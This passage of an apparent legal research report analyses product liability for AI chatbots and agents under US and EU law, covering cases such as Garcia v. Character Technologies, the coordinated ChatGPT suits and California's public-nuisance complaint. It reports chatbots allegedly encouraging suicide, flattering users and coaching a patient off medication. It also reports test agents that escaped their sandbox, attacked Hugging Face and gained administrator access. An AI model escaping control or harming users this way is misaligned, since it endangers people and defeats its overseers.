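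A developer could change the model itself, by training it to agree less readily with users or to refuse certain requests. It could also change the software around the model, for example by adding age checks, a filter that ends a conversation about suicide and displays a helpline, or a rule that an agent must get its owner's permission before spending money or deleting files. The defence lawyers on Mondaq report that plaintiffs often name hard refusals and automatic disengagement as alternative designs, and claim that companies rolled back some safeguards for business reasons. A safeguard that the company once used is a convenient alternative design for plaintiffs, because the company can hardly deny that it was feasible.

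IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes an October 2026 lawsuit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine and that she died two days after her last dose. Their lawyers propose an unusually specific alternative design, taken from OpenAI's Model Spec, which treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users cannot override but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the lawyers wrote. OpenAI has not yet answered in court. Its spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model.

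The comparison shows that OpenAI can write firm rules, but a firm rule may work less well for medicine. A model can recognise a request for the text of a novel more easily than it can tell dangerous dosing advice from ordinary facts about a drug. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and under the risk-utility test jurors would have to consider what those people would lose if the model refused too often.

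Software has one advantage for plaintiffs over most products, because experts can run both the original design and a safer alternative. Suppose they replay a dead user's last conversation a thousand times with each version. The original model encourages suicide in 120 replays, and a safer version that was feasible at the time does so in 30. The safer version avoids three quarters of the dangerous replies, so the plaintiff can argue that it would more likely than not have avoided the one the user received. If it still encouraged suicide in 80 replays, it would avoid only a third, and the plaintiff would not meet that standard. Federal judges have reasoned in this way about medicines. In 1995 the appeals court in the *Daubert* litigation required evidence that the morning sickness drug Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

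A replay cannot show what the user would have done after a better answer. OpenAI makes this point in the Raine case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the boy told ChatGPT he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability covers products, not services. A patient injured by a surgeon has to prove negligence, while a patient injured by a faulty scalpel can sue its maker for the defect. Software is hard to classify because people buy it as they buy goods, but often through a subscription, and the program may run on the seller's computers. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", and The National Law Review thinks this would decide the litigation if a court agreed. The strict liability claims would end, but the plaintiffs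 could still pursue negligence. If the plaintiffs win on this point, the chatbot maker becomes subject to a body of law that some call "highly punitive", according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of lecture slides from George Mason University.

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character A.I., an app where users chat with invented characters, and had fallen in love with one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had presented evidence, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

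Florida's rule on strict liability comes from a legal treatise that lists only physical objects as products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere had refused to treat the ideas and images in video games as products. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as one, in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver, because the claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea in it. Conway found that Garcia complained about both the app's content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and its design. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and imitated human habits such as stuttering.

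Conway held that Character A.I. was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions in it. She allowed the claims for defective design and failure to warn to continue, reasoning that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death, and her ruling does not bind other courts.

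Lawyers have described this ruling in incompatible ways. A Mondaq article says that whether the chatbot was a product remained an open question, although Conway had answered it for the purpose of the case. Mealey's *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds, Speech Protections Don't Apply* (2025) reported that the chatbot was a product and its output was not protected speech, but Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the approach they took to social media. That is a fair account of the trend, but it rests on early rulings in which judges had to accept the plaintiffs' version of events.

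The ruling also matters to developers that supply models for other companies' apps. Garcia sued Google as well, alleging that it had contributed technology and intellectual property to Character A.I. and that the app could not have run without its computing services. A company that makes a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the company takes a substantial part in building it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Conway decided that the allegations against Google were sufficient if true. A developer that only sold a customer access to a general-purpose model would have a better defence than Google, because it would have taken no part in designing the customer's app.

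Before the case settled, the free-speech group FIRE supported an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), writing that it wants courts to apply the First Amendment consistently whatever the technology. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

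### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The cases against OpenAI in California's state courts could produce the next important ruling. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined twelve of them in February under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but it did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Judge Stephen Murphy ruled that one judge should manage the cases, and halted further arguments about whether the complaints were legally sufficient until that judge took over. OpenAI had supported the coordination, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, had opposed it.

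The families' lawyers wrote their petition in November 2025, six months after the *Garcia* ruling, and two of the three organisations that filed it had also brought Garcia's case. They blame the chatbot's features more than particular sentences it produced, including a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that imitate human empathy, excessive agreement with users, prompts that keep the conversation going and constant availability. If the judge follows *Garcia*, claims about such features have the best chance of counting as product claims.

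In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge that about two dozen suits over chatbot harm could become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Families were still fighting their cases against OpenAI at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), and the court does not appear to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

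A federal judge could decide whether ChatGPT is a product before the state court does. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions that she was spying on him. First County Bank is suing for the mother's estate in the coordinated state cases, while Soelberg's own estate is suing in federal court. On 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal suit or pause it until the state case ended, because the two deaths raised different questions, Legal Newsline reports. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product, and the two courts could reach different conclusions.

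On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that these suits rely on consumer protection law, which generally covers services as well as goods. The states can therefore avoid the question of whether ChatGPT is a product.

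### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Even if a chatbot is a product, its developer may claim two protections that technology companies have often used. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

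Section 230 does not fit generative AI well, because the model itself composes the text. A commentary on Mondaq notes that a developer could argue that its model's answers come from other people's writing in the training data. This argument is hard to maintain when the model writes something new in reply to a prompt. In 2023 Altman appeared to tell a Senate committee that his industry should not rely broadly on Section 230, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that the statute might not cover AI output. Section 230 has not been central to the lawsuits over chatbots so far.

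Social media companies have a better argument for immunity, since users write the posts, but plaintiffs have begun to win against them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed a young user, and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to the Mondaq commentary, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content. The judge had repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. Meta says it expects to win on appeal.

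The verdict is less helpful to product liability plaintiffs than it may seem, because the jury found the companies negligent. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat the features of social media platforms as products, but says the courts have yet to settle the question.

The First Amendment is the more serious defence for AI companies. It protects speech from government restriction, including through damages awards, and protects people's right to receive speech. In the social media case, the judge distinguished liability for content from liability for design, and found that the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which protects platforms' choices about what to publish, did not cover harm from design features. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett wondered whether any person makes an expressive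 choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. The defendants in *Garcia* compared their chatbot to a video game, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway thought they had not explained why the comparison held.

The distinction between content and design is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Instagram. Jurors can evaluate endless scrolling without reading any posts, but a chatbot's tendency to flatter users exists only in the words it produces. OpenAI can therefore argue that a complaint about flattery is a complaint about speech. The families can reply that OpenAI created this tendency through training, before anyone used the chatbot, and that they object to the tendency and not to any opinion. This argument may be easier to make about age checks or a missing alarm than about the chatbot's tone.

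*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) suggests that product liability plaintiffs will do better against AI agents than against chatbots. Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might resemble the charts. On that reasoning, an agent that moves money or changes files is more likely to count as a product than a chatbot that discusses philosophy.

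### Would a cyberattack bring massive liability?

Sacks's warning of "massive product-liability exposure" is more accurate for some kinds of attack and loss than for others. Suppose criminals use a commercially available AI agent to break into software that thousands of businesses share. Hospitals postpone operations, some machines are ruined, and companies across the country cannot take payments for a week. The losses total $10 billion.

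The victims could probably call the agent a product if it had carried out the attack itself, because their complaint would be about its actions rather than ideas. They would have a harder time if it had only explained a weakness to a human hacker. OpenAI is making a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people in April 2025. One suit alleges that the suspect, a student, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have designed it to alert someone to a planned attack (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI replies that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court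 to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

To prove a design defect, the victims could argue that the developer should have checked the identity of anyone seeking advanced hacking help, or stopped accounts that scanned thousands of strangers' computers. The developer would answer that security teams use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, and that tighter restrictions would leave more systems open to attack. Jurors would have to estimate how much harm the restrictions would prevent and how much they would cause. The consumer expectations test might not help the victims much, because the criminals who used the agent got what they expected, and the victims were not its consumers.

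Misuse is a bigger obstacle. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as people standing on chairs, but courts have been reluctant to apply that rule to terrorism. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey sued fertiliser makers whose products had allegedly gone into the bomb, arguing that additives could have made the fertiliser harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, finding that the makers had no duty to guard against such deliberate misuse. In the Florida case, OpenAI likewise says that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

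In a cyberattack case, AI developers would find it harder than the fertiliser makers did to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because they have published tests of their models' hacking ability. The misuse defence also would not apply to the kind of attack that prompted the debate, in which agents broke into Hugging Face without a criminal's instructions. However, product liability normally applies only to products that a company has put on the market, and most of those agents ran a model that OpenAI had not sold.

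The victims would then have to prove causation, which includes showing which model the criminals used. This could be difficult because investigators may never catch the attackers, and the developer would hold most of the records. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug hold its makers liable in proportion to their market shares, because the pills were interchangeable and nobody could tell which maker's had caused the injuries. AI models differ too much for this approach to apply easily. Even if the victims identified the model, the developer could argue that the criminals would have used a competitor's model if its own had refused. This argument is more convincing when rival models are better at hacking, so a victim may have the strongest case against a developer whose model was well ahead of the others.

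Despite those obstacles, Sacks would still have a respectable argument if victims could recover all their losses. The economic loss rule, which also limits negligence claims, usually prevents this. California's supreme court applied the rule to product liability in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a case about a truck that bounced violently and cost its owner business. The court decided that the owner could recover lost profits under the seller's warranty but not through strict liability. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for ships in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Strict liability covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product, along with the financial losses that result.

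The invented $10 billion could divide as follows.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable through product liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to patients | $200 million | Yes |
| Ruined machines | $800 million | Yes |
| Business that the machines' owners lost as a result | $2 billion | Usually |
| Business that companies with undamaged machines lost | $7 billion | Usually not |

Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would therefore cost the developer about $3 billion. The amount could be much smaller if the attack had only scrambled data and the computers worked again after technicians reinstalled the software. Courts would then have to decide whether the owners had suffered property damage, and courts have disagreed about this in insurance cases. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that computers had suffered physical damage when they lost their programming in a power cut, but a federal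 appeals court decided in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property. Under the 2003 ruling, only the patients' $200 million would clearly remain.

Suing for negligence might not help the companies in the last row. After a gas leak in Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, nearby businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's supreme court rejected their negligence claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Some states restrict product liability claims even more. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed a gambling addiction suit against the betting company DraftKings because New York law requires a physical injury for a product liability claim, as the defence lawyers on Mondaq note.

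Customers may be able to sue on other grounds. Delta Air Lines says it lost about $500 million when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled its computers in July 2024, and a Georgia judge has let it pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. But Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike, and most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no contract with the AI developer.

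Sacks's warning applies much better to an attack that kills people or wrecks machinery than to one that stops payments for a week. Much of the damage that Amodei feared from a botnet would probably be lost business. A developer that cared only about its own product liability would have good reason to prevent deaths, but a weaker reason to prevent an attack that caused small financial losses at thousands of companies.

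### What slowing down changes

Courts generally judge a design as it was when the company sold the product. The plaintiff's proposed alternative design must have been feasible then, and in most states the danger must have been foreseeable. Suppose one developer spends six months on a chatbot and another spends eighteen, and they release equally dangerous chatbots in the same week. An injured user has the same design claim against either company. The extra year helps the slower developer only if it used the time to produce a safer design or a better warning.

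Waiting can also make the standard harder to meet, because safety methods improve. If a new safeguard becomes practical between January and July, a company that releases a model in July has to answer for leaving it out, whereas it could have defended a January release by saying that the safeguard did not yet exist. In California, showing that more testing would have found nothing is not always a defense, because the court in *Barker* allowed jurors to use hindsight when deciding whether a design contained too much preventable danger.

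A developer that delays its next model may keep an older one on sale for longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026, 21 months after its launch, and many of the pending suits concern that model. If a developer finished a safer successor but delayed it for six months as part of an industry slowdown, someone whom the older model injured in the fourth month could name the successor as the alternative design. The developer would argue that it had sold the older model before the successor existed. The plaintiff would answer that, unlike a carmaker, the company supplies its product again every day and can replace it overnight. Courts have little precedent for deciding whether to judge the design by the date the model was first sold or the date it was last supplied to the user.

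Slowing down is more useful to a developer when its staff spend the time on models already in use. Many states require a seller to warn customers about serious dangers it discovers after the sale, if a reasonable seller would do so. Online developers can do this more cheaply than carmakers, since they can show every user a message the same day. The duty continues during a pause in training. If researchers find during the pause that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, the company has to tell its users or correct the fault. If it does neither, the next plaintiff will have a stronger case than if the company had never looked for the problem.

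## Strict product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products and counts software as a product, which settles a question American judges are still deciding about chatbots. A directive sets out what the laws of the 27 member states must achieve, and each state then passes its own. This one replaces a 1985 directive whose definition of a product left courts and companies unsure whether it covered software.

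The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The first published text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither the old rules nor the new, and the Union corrected it in May. A model already on sale stays under the 1985 rules until its developer modifies it substantially, which roughly means giving it functions and dangers that the original risk assessment did not foresee. Developers therefore had a small reason to hurry in the autumn of 2026, because releasing a model in November rather than January would keep it under the old rules, at least for a time.

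### Who can sue, and for what

Any natural person (a human being, not a company) can claim for damage from a defective product, including bystanders and others who did not buy it. A victim's heirs can also claim, as can an insurer that has paid the victim and taken over the claim.

The claimant normally sues the manufacturer, which for AI means the developer. If the developer is based outside the Union, the claimant can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe. When a faulty model makes another company's app defective, the claimant can recover the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the cost between them. Someone who substantially modifies a model without the developer's consent and puts the result on the market becomes its manufacturer. A developer cannot use its terms of service or any other contract to take away the victim's rights.

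Software counts as a product whether it sits on a phone or runs on the seller's servers, so OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a "software based service" would fail in Europe. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a directive's articles and help courts interpret them, mention AI systems by name. But the recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from what counts as a product.

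The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, had already made a similar distinction in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, but mistakenly printed "two to five hours" instead of minutes. A reader who left it on her foot for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

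A developer whose chatbot gives bad medical advice will argue that it is like the newspaper. The claimant can reply that the chatbot composed the advice while running, and that the recitals treat software as a product partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". The claimant's argument seems better, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

A claimant can recover only for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for destroyed or corrupted data. The defective product itself is excluded, as are property used only for professional purposes and data with any professional use. A plumber who takes her van to work and on holiday can claim for the van, but not for a folder of photographs that she also shows to customers. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not covered on their own, so the customer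 whose savings an AI agent wired to a stranger would probably have to rely on contract law or on the bank.

### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so the test is closer to the American consumer expectations test than to a weighing of risks and benefits. Relevant circumstances include the product's design, its foreseeable use, its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, for example by children, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. According to a recital that is especially important for AI, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

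Claimants have difficulty proving their case when the developer holds the test results and employs the people who understand them. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents. Judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who reads a document.

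This is a large change in countries where the parties to a lawsuit have had little right to see each other's files. Germany has gone further than the directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court presumes parts of the case in certain situations:

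- It presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

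The last presumption matters most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works internally. Having to show only likelihood helps claimants considerably in Europe, where many courts otherwise require a high degree of probability. In the United States, "more likely than not" is already the ordinary standard. The developer can rebut every presumption.

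### The defence for undiscoverable dangers

A developer that loses on defect and causation can still avoid liability by proving one of a few defences. The most important for AI is the development risk defence, which requires showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the developer itself knew. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the 1985 directive, the Court of Justice confirmed that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its adviser gave the example of research published only in Chinese, in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. A danger that a rival laboratory had discovered and kept secret might also count as inaccessible.

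In AI cases, much will depend on how the court describes the defect. Suppose a model encourages self-harm, but only in very long conversations that mix two languages. If the defect is that specific behaviour, the developer may persuade a court that no existing test would have found it. If the defect is the model's tendency to misbehave in unusual conversations, the defence would fail, because researchers have known of that tendency for years. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the legal test as specific to the product and the defect, which favours the developer, but the recital on unexpected behaviour favours the claimant.

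Member states can also reject the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A chatbot developer could therefore use the defence in Germany but not in Finland.

The other defences are narrower. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at launch, but not if the defect comes from software under its control or from a missing safety update. It can also show that a legal requirement caused the defect, which is much harder than showing that it obeyed the law. A hacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, though the victim's own negligence may. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect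 and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Updates and free software

Developers of online models remain responsible for them after launch, because a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If an update in June makes a chatbot more dangerous, the developer cannot escape liability by arguing that the version it launched in January was safe. It may also be liable for failing to send an update that safety required. The recitals add that the directive does not oblige companies to provide updates, but a company that stops supplying them may have to pay for harm that results.

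The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market, but supplying it for money does, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software. If a university releases a model without charge and a company builds it into a paid medical app, a patient injured by the app can sue the company but not the university. The exemption is less clear for a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, because the gift might be part of its commercial activity.

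### How pace affects a claim

Like American strict liability, the directive gives a developer no defence for having worked slowly. Records of an extra year of testing could help a little with the defence for undiscoverable dangers, since a long and competent search that found nothing is some evidence that the danger could not have been found. But an academic paper describing the danger would defeat that argument, however long the developer had tested.

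The defence can also weaken after a model's release. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027, and in September university researchers publish a method that reveals a dangerous tendency in it. Because the developer still controls the model, it can no longer claim the defect was undiscoverable if the tendency hurts someone in November. As in the United States, a pause spent on safety research could therefore give developers more to repair in their older models.

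Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a victim cannot win just by showing that the company was holding back a safer successor. This rule may be more favorable to a slow developer than American law. A court can still consider the successor as one factor, particularly if the company could have added the same safeguards to the older model.

Member states cannot reduce the liability of a developer that slows down, because the directive bars them from limiting liability under it. Its recitals specifically rule out financial ceilings. By contrast, the 1985 directive let states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. Exempting developers that slow down would require new EU legislation.

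### A patient and a hacked company

Suppose a man in Vienna asks a chatbot launched in 2027 how to restart his blood thinner after an operation. The chatbot recommends twice the safe dose, and he suffers a serious bleed and loses six months' wages. He can sue as an injured person, and the chatbot counts as a product unless the court treats its answer as mere information. He can ask for the developer's test results on medical questions. Once he establishes that the chatbot was defective, the court may presume that the defect caused his bleed, because overdoses of blood thinners typically cause bleeding. The developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have known chatbots get doses wrong. Its best remaining argument, which might reduce the award, is that he carelessly ignored the hospital's written instructions.

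Suppose an AI agent sold in Europe breaks into a logistics company, wipes its customer records and stops its deliveries for a week. Even if the agent is defective, the company cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. An individual could not claim for these losses either, because the servers and records are used for professional purposes and the lost sales are pure economic loss. The company has to rely on its contracts or on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

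The same limits greatly weaken product liability as a threat to a developer whose AI enables a cyberattack. In the hypothetical $10 billion attack on American businesses, product liability might have covered about $3 billion, including $800 million of ruined machines. The European rules would also exclude the machines, leaving little beyond the $200 million for injured patients. Constantin wrote that Europe had reached the same conclusion about liability as Sacks, but for the kind of attack that worried Amodei, the European version would put less pressure on developers.

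### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had planned a companion law that could have helped the logistics company. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as consumers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about AI systems that the EU classifies as high-risk. In some cases they would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. Claimants would still have had to prove the carelessness, so a developer's haste would have mattered in a way it does not under the product rules.

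The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among legislators. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the formal withdrawal came later that year, amid worries about over-regulation and pressure from American deregulation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

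Members of the European Parliament debated the withdrawal again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act, the Union's main safety law for AI, already provides a full rulebook. But that law aims to prevent harm and does not compensate anyone, and parts of it do not yet apply. Kokalari led Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part of it. The delay also weakens product claims, because a claimant cannot use the breach of a safety rule to raise a presumption of defect until the rule applies.

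### National laws

At least four member states have completed their legislation. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in late summer, and Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland listed only Hungary and Croatia in early November, although Lithuania's parliament had passed its act in June. Sweden will be late, because the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed starting date. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft as of 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

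The delays matter because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so a person injured in a country that is late in implementing it cannot rely on it directly against a developer. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that fails, the victim may be able to sue the state for its delay.

The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, may also extend strict product liability to software and AI. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed this in October, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

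### Criticism from business and from consumers

Businesses object mainly to the presumptions. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* argues that the claimant nominally keeps the burden of proof but that the presumptions might significantly erode it in practice. It can be very hard for a developer to prove that a model did not cause something, especially when nobody fully understands why the model produced a given answer. According to the recitals, the aim is to avoid reversing the burden. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the manufacturer, which knows more about the product, can contest everything, including whether proof was really that difficult. This is a fair answer to the objection if judges are strict about when proof is "excessively" difficult.

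Finland and Sweden have dropped "excessive" from their draft laws, Eversheds Sutherland reports, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions and warns that differing national laws could fragment the single market, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Companies could argue that the directive forbids states to be stricter or more lenient except where it expressly allows a choice, which it does not do on this point. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the Finnish and Swedish wording is lawful.

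Consumer groups think the directive does too little. BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European consumer associations, campaigned to shift the burden of proof to manufacturers and to abolish the development risk defence, under which an injured person bears the cost of a danger that the manufacturer introduced. The directive justifies the defence on the grounds that risk should be shared fairly and that it would be unreasonable to make companies pay for dangers nobody could have known about. Supporters add that the defence keeps companies willing to innovate. But legislators expressly recognised that machine learning makes it harder for victims to prove their cases, and the same opacity may help a developer show that a defect was undiscoverable. For dangers that are new to science, the victim's protection will depend on how strictly courts read the defence and on whether the country has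 rejected it, as Finland has.

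## Harm from models that have not been sold

Product liability could not have helped Hugging Face, in the United States or Europe, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test and had not sold them. Negligence law applies even before a sale, as do public nuisance and unfair competition law, which state officials have already used against OpenAI. Courts could also apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, as the law professor Gabriel Weil wants.

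### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint claims that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as a clear road or clean water. In California it has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. A private person can sue over one only after suffering a special kind of harm, but the state can sue on everyone's behalf and ask a judge to remove the danger before it injures anybody. That makes public nuisance law useful after an event like the July attack, which alarmed people about what could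 follow but did so little damage that a negligence suit would recover little money.

Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing was itself the nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was foreseeable, because the company knew of the models' dangers and still ran them, with too little supervision, in a test environment that agents could break out of. In the complaint, the state weighs the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing, a comparison much like the Hand formula's.

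OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but these are cases that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and they may differ greatly in seriousness. Some incidents in the complaint were serious. The state says that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

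The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's complaint alleges in part that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). California could win on this point even if the judge thought the testing itself was reasonable, because a false statement about safety can break the law even if no one is hacked.

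The state wants court orders against further violations, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. KPBS also mentions monetary damages, but these remedies are not designed to compensate Hugging Face. The penalties could be trivial for OpenAI, whose annual revenue West Virginia puts at more than $25 billion in its own suit, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 for 80 of them. The total would be much larger if a court counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted individual brochures and instruction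 leaflets.

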